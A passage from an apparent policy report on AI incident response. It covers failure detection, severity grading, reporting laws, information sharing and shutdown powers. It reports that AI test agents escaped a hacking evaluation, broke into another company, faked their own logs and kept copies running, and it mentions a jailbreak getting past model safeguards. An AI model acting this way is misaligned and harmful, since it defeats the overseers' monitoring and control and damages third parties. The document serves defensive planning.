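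Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Developers, cloud providers, operators and agencies would each file what they would do in a set of scenarios, including the condition that would make them act. The authority would then look for conflicts, such as a developer intending to stop a faulty model within five minutes when a hospital needs twenty minutes' warning. Companies could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act as promised.

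Companies will probably resist the bond. A detailed filing would also help an attacker who wanted to provoke a shutdown, so Mengesha would restrict access to the filings. A developer and its ten most critical customers could exchange one-page plans this month and find many of the same conflicts without waiting for a national registry.

### Contact across borders

An AI failure can start in one country and cause damage in another, and officials will have little time to negotiate. Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. Its main example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement between governments to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. A full draft had existed for years before adoption became politically possible. Chatham House thinks such drafts need fixed core obligations, parts that governments can adapt to the crisis, and existing bodies to enforce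 them.

The Kigali example shows that having a text ready can shorten a negotiation, but it is weak evidence about emergencies because no country had to phase down a gas immediately. For the first hours of an emergency, smaller arrangements are more promising, such as an agreement that lets one country's security agency ask another's to identify a server. Chatham House also suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, which would not require a new treaty.

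Contact between the United States and China is the hardest case and perhaps the most important. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use almost the same words. In the sentences about the channel, neither government names the agencies that will answer it or defines an incident. After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't establish whom an official should call about an escaped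 AI agent.

Hotlines can work between rivals. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times after the Cuban Missile Crisis, according to the defence publication War on the Rocks. Washington's hotlines with Beijing have a much worse record. Elmgren and Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that Beijing left calls unanswered after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade and after a 2001 collision between military aircraft. The defence line between the two countries also requires 48 hours' notice, by which time an AI failure could have spread worldwide. In 2023, China's defence minister declined a call about a balloon because the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

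Before the September announcement, Elmgren and Koh proposed a design meant to avoid these problems. Civilian agencies would run the channel, because governments tend to suspend military contacts during disputes. The State Department could lead for the US, with technical support from CAISI, and China's foreign ministry could work with the country's internet regulator. The two sides would exchange only technical facts and would use the channel regularly, so that staff knew one another before an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue modelled on an existing agreement about military encounters at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something.

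Elmgren and Koh would exclude incidents that are clearly hostile and that one side blames on the other's government. That keeps accusations out of the channel, but in the first hour nobody may know whether a state is responsible. Officials should therefore be free to call before they have decided who is responsible, and to ask whether a server belongs to a known company and whether its operator can stop it.

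A joint plan should name the one national office that places this call and list the facts that office needs from the developer, such as server addresses, the time of the first activity and whether the agents are still running. Because such calls have gone unanswered before, the plan should not make any containment step depend on a reply.

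## Detecting, grading and reporting a failure

Somebody has to decide that a failure is under way before a dispatcher switches to paper or an official calls another government. Different people usually hold different parts of the evidence. A developer's monitor flags odd network traffic, a cloud provider notices a heavy load on a few machines, a dispatcher complains about a wrong address, and a victim finds an unfamiliar server name in its logs. By 17 July 2026, OpenAI had its alerts, Hugging Face had its own evidence and law enforcement had Hugging Face's complaint, but nobody had combined the three.

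### From scattered signals to a declared incident

Staff can rarely establish the cause at this stage. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a presentation at NIST's May workshop, explains that AI failures depend heavily on the setting, the data and the model components involved, and that it is hard to infer causes from what people can observe. For now, staff only need to confirm that something happened, which takes four steps:

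1. Write down what someone saw, when, and on which system, without guessing at the cause.
2. Ask somebody who holds different evidence. A developer might ask its cloud provider which machines made a connection, and a hospital might ask another hospital whether it sees the same errors.
3. Declare an incident if the second source agrees, or if nobody can explain the signal within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes.
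4. Give the incident one reference number and tell everyone who uses the same component, so that later reports end up in the same file.

The second source has to be independent of the first. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the research group METR found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Faked logs could fool any number of monitors that read them. An agent would find it harder to fake the cloud provider's records or a phone call to the suspected victim.

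False alarms interrupt useful work, and when they are frequent, staff start to ignore alerts. A missed failure keeps spreading. If a false alarm costs F and a missed failure costs M, staff should act once the probability of a real failure exceeds F/(F + M). Pausing one agent for ten minutes might cost $100 and missing an escape might cost $1 million, so a pause is worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above about 0.01%. If taking the model offline for every customer would cost as much as the escape, staff should wait until an escape is more likely than not.

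Because real escapes are rare, most alerts will be false even with a good monitor. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and ten of them break their limits. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest would raise about 509 alerts, of which fewer than 2% are real. An alert this uncertain justifies pausing the flagged agent but not taking the model offline. If a check of network records then confirms eight of the nine real cases and five of the 500 false ones, about 62% of the confirmed alerts are real, and a stronger response makes sense. The check also missed one real case, so a paused agent shouldn't resume merely because the check found nothing.

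Planners can test a trigger in a similar way before they adopt it. The sample ambulance plan above starts when two dispatch centres report errors within 30 minutes. If 40 centres share the agent and each reports an error by chance about once every 30 days, two unrelated reports would arrive within 30 minutes of each other roughly 13 times a year. All 40 centres would then switch to radio and paper needlessly more than once a month. Requiring three reports would cut the false alarms to about one in six years, but patients would wait longer in a real failure. A compromise is for the two reporting centres to switch at once while the other 38 prepare. Those 38 would switch only if a third report arrives or the developer confirms a fault.

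False alarms also do more harm when organisations don't know how far a failure reaches. Japan AISI warns that organisations may suspend entire systems unnecessarily if they don't know the scope of an AI incident. An up-to-date list of who uses which model version would reduce that risk with fewer resources than a better monitor would need.

### A severity scale for AI

Once staff have declared an incident, everyone else can use its severity grade to judge how urgently to respond. NIST, NSA and CISA left common severity scores for AI to future work, but planners could start from the six-level scale that the US government uses for cyber incidents, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*.

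| Level | Colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Expected to have a measurable impact on areas such as public safety, national security or the economy |
| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

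The scale is part of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments on it until February 2025. Under the draft, a coordination group would bring federal agencies together in a major incident, with the FBI leading the investigation and CISA helping the victims. US agencies generally consider an incident significant enough for such a group once it reaches Level 3.

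The levels measure expected harm, which is exactly what nobody knows in the first hours after an agent escapes. For AI, the person assigning the grade should record three more facts:

- **Spread:** how many organisations use the same model, version or supplier, whether or not they have complained.
- **Reversibility:** whether anybody can undo the effects. A developer can restore an earlier model version in minutes, but nobody can recall stolen weights or published patient records.
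- **Continuing activity:** whether the system is still acting. An agent that is still running may change its behaviour when responders block it.

CISA's separate scoring method for cyber incidents already accounts for how recoverable an incident is and how much other sectors depend on the victim. The more important addition is whether an AI system is still active.

We suggest a simple rule: staff would choose the US level from the known harm, then add one level if the system is still acting or if nobody knows how far the failure has spread. They would add only one level even if both were true, so that they could not declare a national emergency because of ignorance alone. Reversibility would affect the timing of the response rather than the level. If the harm is permanent, responders should start containment without waiting for a second source.

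The table applies this rule to two invented events.

| | Faulty ambulance dispatch | Escaped test agent |
|---|---|---|
| What people know | An update has sent ambulances from two centres to wrong addresses, and several patients have waited longer | An agent has used stolen passwords to rent machines at two cloud providers, and no service has stopped |
| US level from known harm | 3 (Orange) | 2 (Yellow) |
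| Spread | 38 other centres use the update | Unknown |
| Reversibility | The developer can restore the old version, but harm to patients may be permanent | Staff can change the passwords but cannot recall anything the agent copied |
| Still acting? | Yes | Yes |
| Working level | 4 (Red) | 3 (Orange) |
| When to lower it | Every centre has switched to radio and paper | Both providers confirm that the machines have stopped, and a search finds no others |

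If incidents were graded by harm alone, the escaped agent would stay at Level 2, and the developer might tell nobody outside the company. Raising it one level brings in federal agencies while there is still time to find other copies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* similarly argues that escalation across borders must happen early enough for joint containment to help.

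Responders know little at the start of almost every incident, so this rule will overstate the severity of many. To limit this, a named person should review the grade every hour and write down what is still unknown. Planners should also check that different people reach the same grade. They could give staff at two companies the same dozen sample events to grade, and rewrite the rule if the answers often differ by more than one level.

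### What the law requires companies to report

Legal reporting duties each have their own definition of an incident and their own deadline, and don't follow this scale. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), usually called SB 53, contains the most detailed duty for AI developers in the United States. Existing rules for banks and essential services also apply when the fault lies in an AI system. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), an academic proposal, would set a stricter deadline for developers than any of the AI laws normally do.

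The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What counts | First report due | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developer to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025; the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
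| EU code of practice | Developers that signed, to the AI Office | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes, as a voluntary way to comply with the Act |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider to a national market surveillance authority | The same harms as in the first row | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice not before December 2027, after a postponement of the high-risk rules |
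| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", described below | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The same definition as SB 53 | 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |
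| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Operators of essential services to CISA | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | No, CISA has yet to finish the rule |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms to their regulator | Major incidents in information technology, including faults | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Yes, since January 2025 |
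| Ortega's proposal | Developer to a government agency | Any event that weakens a claim in the company's published-model safety argument | Immediately, and within 24 hours at most | No |

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its four kinds of critical safety incident are:

- theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that results in death or bodily injury;
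- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

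A foreign state could therefore steal a model and keep it for a future war without triggering a report. The report can also be very short, with just the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved internal use. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

SB 53's provision on federal rules may be the more useful part of the law for a joint plan. California can designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and developers can then comply with that instead of the state requirements. This could reduce duplicate reports in an emergency if the federal government creates a suitable reporting duty. A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also give developers 15 days to report.

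DORA comes closest to what an emergency manager needs, although it covers only the financial sector. Firms judge severity by factors such as the number of clients affected, the length of the outage, the number of countries involved and any loss of data. They must send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the initial report and a final report about a month later. A bank whose shared AI system makes wrong payments must assess the effects the same way whether the cause is an attacker, an agent or a bad update.

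Ortega would settle the definition of an incident in advance. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", an evidence-based argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Any event that weakened a claim in this argument would count as an incident. If the developer had claimed that its model could not help a novice attack a power grid, and then found a novice using it to attack one, it would have to report this within 24 hours, even if the attack failed.

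The proposal borrows from industries that report failures before anybody is hurt. In 2024, a US nuclear plant notified its regulator that a secondary containment building hadn't worked for eight hours, although no meltdown was expected. Nuclear operators have between one and 24 hours to report, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours after a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. These are good precedents for reporting near-misses, but a broken containment building is much easier to recognise than an AI agent behaving strangely.

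Relying on the developer's own claims creates two difficulties. Ortega acknowledges that companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, so an agency might need to review the argument before release. People could also disagree about what "weakens" a claim. Apollo Research, where Ortega worked on the proposal, warns that a definition can be too narrow to catch threats, too broad to manage, or so complicated that attackers gain time while staff interpret it.

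### Did the July 2026 incident have to be reported?

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's emergency office testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The legal position was less clear. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that three of the four categories require actual harm of a kind that nobody suffered in July. The fourth, on deception, has several parts. They found it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI, since public information did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably didn't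 apply. They thought the last part, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to satisfy.

METR's finding about the faked logs came out in late August, after both the hearing and this analysis. It makes deception much easier to show, so the case now rests mainly on the question of catastrophic risk, which an on-call engineer can't resolve at night. Arnold and Llerena rightly object that the current definition requires a company to already have the information a report is meant to produce.

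The next table shows whether each rule would have covered OpenAI, and when a first report would have been due if the reporting period had started on 20 July, the day OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection. The date is hypothetical for rules that did not apply.

| Rule | Did July meet the definition? | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act alone | Probably not, because none of the listed harms clearly occurred | No fixed date |
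| EU code of practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach, though its application to an unreleased model is uncertain | 25 July |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable | 4 August |
| RAISE Act | Same definition, but not yet in force | 23 July |
| US critical infrastructure reporting act | The intrusion might have qualified, but the rule was not in force and may not cover either company | 23 July |
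| DORA | No, since neither company is a financial firm | None |
| Ortega's proposal | Not for the unreleased model, because the proposal covers only models in public use | 21 July |

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so it could have met all these deadlines by sending the same announcement to the authorities.

OpenAI has since asked California to widen SB 53 to cover models in training and evaluation, and conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face. It might not cover an agent that files false visa applications or takes over its own developer's servers, so legislators should also include control incidents inside the company.

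### The days before the clock starts

A reporting deadline that runs from awareness does not shorten the time it takes to become aware. The agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face was on 13 July, a week before OpenAI recognised its own models' activity on 20 July. Responders had traced the first alert to the hacking test on 27 June, 23 days before OpenAI's recognition. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to one hour would have moved a report from 4 August to 20 July, but it wouldn't have shortened those 23 days.

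Starting the reporting clock earlier would have mattered more. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that discovery had started a 24-hour clock, OpenAI would have had to report by 6 July, three days before the attack began by Hugging Face's account. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the product's maker on 6 July, so sending a short notice to an authority as well would have taken little extra work.

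The notice might not have prevented the attack. Officials had no obvious power to stop the tests from resuming on 7 July, and they could have filed the notice and forgotten it. But Hugging Face reported an unidentified AI attacker by 16 July, and an official with both reports could have called OpenAI that day, four days before the companies made the connection themselves.

The simplest way for legislators to start the reporting clock earlier would be to list observable events, such as an agent gaining administrator rights or using a network connection that nobody gave it. The clock would start when a monitor or employee recorded the event, whether or not anyone understood it. A list is easy to apply, but it needs regular updates because agents will do things that nobody listed.

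US health privacy law uses a more flexible test, treating a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. A similar rule for AI would penalise a company that ignored its alerts. But courts and regulators would have to judge diligence afterwards, when warnings look more obvious than they did at the time. The rule therefore works better as a basis for penalties than as an instruction to staff.

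Either approach also needs a duty to monitor. Otherwise, a reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of a failure gives the company a reason not to look for one. OpenAI's proposal for California includes such a duty. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If only an assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum for assessments, companies have a reason to skip them or do them badly.

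### Sharing between companies

Even without a law requiring it, developers can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) about threats such as a new way to defeat a model's safeguards or signs that someone is trying to steal a model. In March 2025, the forum announced that all its members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, had signed an agreement to share such information.

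Anthropic began reviewing its own test runs on 23 July because of OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had privately described its agents' behaviour to other developers on 5 July, Anthropic could have begun up to 18 days earlier. The warning would not automatically have reached Hugging Face, which was not a member of the forum. A joint plan should therefore let the forum pass urgent warnings to likely victims through the authority's contact point.

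Hugging Face later briefed a much wider audience of 650 chief information security officers, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*. Such briefings are excellent for learning, but they come too late to contain an attack.

#### Competition law

Developers compete for the same customers, so their lawyers worry about anything that resembles coordination. Sharing server names and stolen credentials carries little antitrust risk. In 2014, the US antitrust agencies advised that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break competition law.

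Information about dangerous capabilities is more sensitive. If two developers find that their next models can attack power grids and agree to delay both, customers could accuse them of restricting competition, even though the delay makes everyone safer. The forum could reduce this risk by sharing the technical finding without release dates or prices and letting each company decide for itself what to do. An agreed pause would probably need government approval, or at least the clear guidance that Meserole requested.

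#### Liability

A warning to a competitor can become evidence in a lawsuit, and if a developer wrongly blames a supplier for an AI agent's escape, the supplier may lose customers. Even so, a US task force of companies and government departments concluded in CISA's *Preliminary Considerations of Paths to Enable Improved Multi-Directional Sharing of SCRI* (2025) that threat information about supply chains has to flow in every direction between industry and government. Sharing only observations would limit the legal risk. For example, "Agents reached the internet from this test environment on Tuesday" is more useful to the supplier's other customers than an accusation of negligence, and easier to defend.

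Sharing can also inadvertently trigger reporting obligations, and FMF warns against schemes that do this. If a message warning a competitor proved that a developer had "discovered" an incident, the developer's lawyers might tell staff not to send one until they were sure. A law could avoid this by saying that a warning sent in good faith does not by itself start the time limit for a full report, although the developer should still have to send the short first notice.

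#### Public records and leaks

Companies also fear that journalists or competitors will obtain whatever they send to an agency. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from California's public-records law. The emergency office can still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, though companies' trade secrets may be redacted (CalMatters, 2025).

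The exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents under the Act. A developer that voluntarily reports an event below that threshold, as OpenAI might have done in July, may therefore have less protection than one that reports a critical incident. California could fix this by extending the exemption to voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses.

Too much secrecy can also keep information from authorities that could act on it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict what a state agency can share about companies' internal use of AI, because a small state office may be unable to act on a national security threat. They note that Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries' authorities under confidentiality agreements. The United States could negotiate such an agreement before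 it needs one.

Exemptions don't prevent leaks, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. Security teams already label documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, which runs from "red", for named recipients only, to "clear", for anyone. The US agencies marked their October practices "clear". A label works only if people respect it, so the safest approach is to send each recipient only what they need. A hospital needs to know which version to stop using, but the details of a software flaw could wait until the maker has fixed it.

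### Early partial reports or late complete ones

The right deadline for a report depends on its purpose. Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that policymakers should tie reporting rules to their public purposes. Emergency managers need a rough warning at once, but investigators and legislators can wait weeks for an accurate account and would gain little from a hasty one.

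Companies have good reason to worry about how officials and journalists will treat mistakes in early reports, but waiting doesn't prevent mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* traces how Hugging Face's account changed. The first notice, on 16 July, reported access to some internal datasets and credentials and left the effect on customers open. A detailed reconstruction followed on 27 July, and the company later corrected its description of the datasets and the length of the attack. On 30 July, it also clarified that the maintainers of ExploitGym, the hacking test, had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. The 16 July notice was the most useful of these documents for containing the incident because it prompted OpenAI to get in touch within a day.

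Arnold and Llerena recommend sending a simple notice first where a fuller report would interfere with containment, and a thorough report once the incident is over. They would also allow more time to report many events, including ones like the break-in at Hugging Face. That seems too slow for the events of July, because OpenAI was still finding running copies of the model on 29 July, and a victim on another service could not have known to look for them.

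Ortega's first report covers only what led up to the incident, what effects it has had and what the company has done about it, so it is short enough to write during an emergency. For AI, the company should also report whether the system is still acting, which addresses and credentials the system has used, and whom to call. It should mark each answer as confirmed, suspected or unknown. The company should be able to correct an honest mistake without a penalty, and should not name an outside culprit in the first report.

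The full report can address the harder questions officials will have, several of which Arnold and Llerena list: how difficult the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, whether staff had seen similar behaviour before, and how long detection and containment took. Answering them may require access to people and logs, so the authority needs investigative powers as well as a reporting form.

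Urgent notices also have to be fairly rare. If there were hundreds or thousands of escapes over the summer, as some researchers believe, reporting each one within 24 hours would overwhelm a small office, and the serious reports might go unread. Developers could report minor incidents and near-misses in a monthly batch, with names removed where possible.

A joint plan can set this timetable by contract now. For a working grade of Level 3 or higher on the scale above, the developer would phone the contact point within an hour of declaring the incident and send a one-page notice within 24 hours. The developer would also send an update whenever the grade changed and a full report within 60 days of the incident's end, the limit the EU code already sets for final reports.

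## Ordering and carrying out a shutdown

While a developer prepares its first notice, somebody also has to decide how much of the AI system to stop. Switching off the whole system is rarely the best first step, because it may cut off thousands of customers to stop one faulty agent. Planners can instead arrange containment in steps, each of which stops more of the system than the last and usually does more harm to the people who rely on it.

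### The containment ladder

The speeds below are rough estimates for a developer that has prepared each step. Planners should replace them with times from their own drills.

| Step | Speed | Side effects | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict an account | Seconds to minutes | One customer loses access; an attacker may open another account | One person on duty at the developer; an operator, for its own agents |
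| Slow the system | Minutes | Delays for everyone, which can be dangerous in urgent work | Developer; cloud provider, by reducing computing power |
| Disable a capability, such as running code | Minutes if a switch exists, days or weeks if engineers must build a filter | Legitimate users lose the capability; filters also block harmless requests | Developer; an operator, for permissions it granted |
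| Return to an earlier version | Minutes to hours | Old faults come back; customers' software may not work with it | Developer |
| Suspend | Minutes to hours | Every dependent service needs its fallback at once | Developer; cloud provider, by cutting network access |
| Shut down | Hours to days, because staff must find every copy | As for suspension, with a slower restart and possible loss of evidence | Two authorised people at the developer; cloud providers, for their own machines |

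When a developer suspends a model, it stops serving customers but keeps the model ready to run. A shutdown stops every running copy, including those the developer's own staff are using. In July 2026, suspending customers' access would not have stopped the agents, because they were running inside OpenAI's research network.

Responders don't have to start with the mildest measure. Slowing a system helps when the harm grows with the number of actions, as when an agent is guessing passwords, and it gives people time to read what the agent is doing. But if an agent is giving ambulances the wrong addresses, slowing it would make things worse, because the addresses would still be wrong and would also arrive late. Returning to an earlier version can fix a bad update, but it doesn't stop an agent that is already using stolen credentials on someone else's machines.

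A plan can therefore name a first step for each scenario and a time limit for it to work. If a state's hackers are using accounts with an AI developer, the developer might first block the accounts it knows about. If the same commands appear from new accounts within an hour, it would stop the model from running code for all unverified customers.

Staff should normally cut an agent's network access and revoke its credentials, then copy its memory and logs before stopping the machines, because stopping a machine can erase evidence. If people are in immediate danger, staff should stop the machines first.

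### Circuit breakers and escalation

Automatic circuit breakers, which Gruetzemacher proposes for accidental losses of control, could respond to failures that move too fast for a person to choose a response. Nuclear reactors have them, and so do electrical grids, which disconnect equipment when the frequency strays too far from normal. A bank could install one that holds all payments by AI agents if the rate of those payments rises to five times normal within a minute. Gruetzemacher wants the breakers to fail safe, so that a broken one disconnects the system instead of leaving it running.

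Circuit breakers reset quickly, which is a weakness against an adversarial system. For such a system, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in steps. Each step needs approval from more senior people than the last, and responders keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. Circuit breakers are politically easy to install now, but preparing for escalation would need authorisation at the national security level.

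He divides both kinds of containment into three severity classes, according to how much infrastructure responders have to restrict.

| Class | Restriction | Circuit breakers for accidental failures | Escalation against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local, up to a single facility | Automatic kill switches, isolation, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of chosen systems, use of other AI systems against it |
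| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

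A developer can take most steps on the containment ladder without outside help, so those steps belong to Class 0. Gruetzemacher expects a large jump from Class 0 to Class 1. An incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many agents or copies, so closing two or three data centres would seldom be enough. A joint plan should therefore include emergency contacts at every large cloud provider, even those the developer doesn't use.

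Companies and agencies cannot arrange a Class 2 shutdown between themselves. Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humans are about to lose power over the future, because cutting off electricity, food and medical supplies could harm billions of people. He generally advises against automatic triggers at this level, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

In the first hour, responders may not know whether a failure is accidental or adversarial. One solution is to let the circuit breaker act automatically but require a person to reset it. If the system tries to bypass the block, responders should treat the failure as adversarial.

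Gradual escalation can also warn a capable system and give it time to act. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a system escapes its developer's control but before it sets up backup copies elsewhere. Starting with closer monitoring would waste that period, so responders who have good evidence of an escape should go straight to the most severe step immediately available. They should also be slow to relax it, because an adversarial system might hide a copy that restarts when networks return, forcing responders to start over.

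### When a shutdown is worth its cost

Suppose many banks share a model that may be about to cause a $20 billion loss. Shutting it down would cost $150 million and avert the whole loss, while slowing it would cost $30 million and avert half. The expected benefit of each step is the probability of the loss times the amount averted, minus the cost of the step.

| Chance of disaster | Shut down | Slow |
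|---|---|---|
| 2% | $400m − $150m = **$250m** | $200m − $30m = **$170m** |
| 0.5% | $100m − $150m = **−$50m** | $50m − $30m = **$20m** |

At 2%, shutting down has a higher expected value than slowing down. At 0.5%, slowing down is the better option, and shutting down is worse than doing nothing. The better option of the two changes at 1.2%, and below 0.3% slowing down is also worse than doing nothing.

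Responders working at night with incomplete logs cannot reliably tell a 0.5% chance of disaster from a 2% chance. If they think the two equally likely, the average is 1.25%, and shutting down beats slowing by only $5 million ($100 million against $95 million). A check that established which figure was right would be worth up to $35 million, provided it finished before the disaster began. In a close case like this, responders would do better to slow the system and run the check than to argue about the probability.

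This calculation's most serious omission is time. Slowing the model may not preserve the option of an effective shutdown later, because an adversarial agent could use the delay to copy itself, and a shutdown would then avert much less harm. This is less likely with an accidental fault, so slowing the model is safer in that case.

The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. The developer and its customers would bear most of the $150 million, while the $20 billion might fall on savers who have never heard of the model. A developer that counted only its own losses would wait too long to shut the model down. If the model also served hospitals, patients could die because of a shutdown, and planners should consider those deaths separately from financial losses. They should first rule out any step that would leave people in danger without a fallback, unless leaving the system running would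 endanger more people.

### Who can order a shutdown today

#### United States

The US government has already used a law written for another purpose to force a widely used model offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a letter received at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

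Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Amazon researchers had then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials first asked Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed.

The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for all users. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Officials could avoid such surprises by asking a developer, before they write an order, which restrictions it can carry out.

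The government restored access in stages, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifting the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, but that is much less disruptive than 19 days without the model. Anthropic had not yet built the filter on 12 June, which is a good reason to prepare the middle steps of the ladder in advance.

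Officials published neither the order nor its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department has regularly used this power for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the June order as the first known use of its kind.

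An export law is a poor basis for containment because it governs only foreigners' access. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American could have kept using the same bypass. The law also provides no obvious way to stop an agent running inside its developer's own network under American staff, as happened in July.

#### European Union

The EU's power is broader but less suited to emergencies. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce its risks, restrict its availability, or withdraw or recall it. The Commission has been able to enforce such requests with fines since August 2026, and it doesn't have to wait for an incident. But the article sets no emergency timetable, and withdrawal from the market is a remedy for unsafe products. The Act also largely excludes testing before release, so the Commission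 probably couldn't have used this power to stop OpenAI's test in July.

#### United Kingdom

The UK government has rejected a dedicated shutdown power. *Alex Sobel's amendment* proposed letting ministers order data centres, or AI systems in them, to be shut down during a security or operational emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the power was meant for catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones made a similar proposal and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

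The Cabinet Office replied in September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*). It argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a strong argument about access to foreign models, but it is weaker against Sobel's proposal, because an agent running in a British data centre stops when the machines there are shut down.

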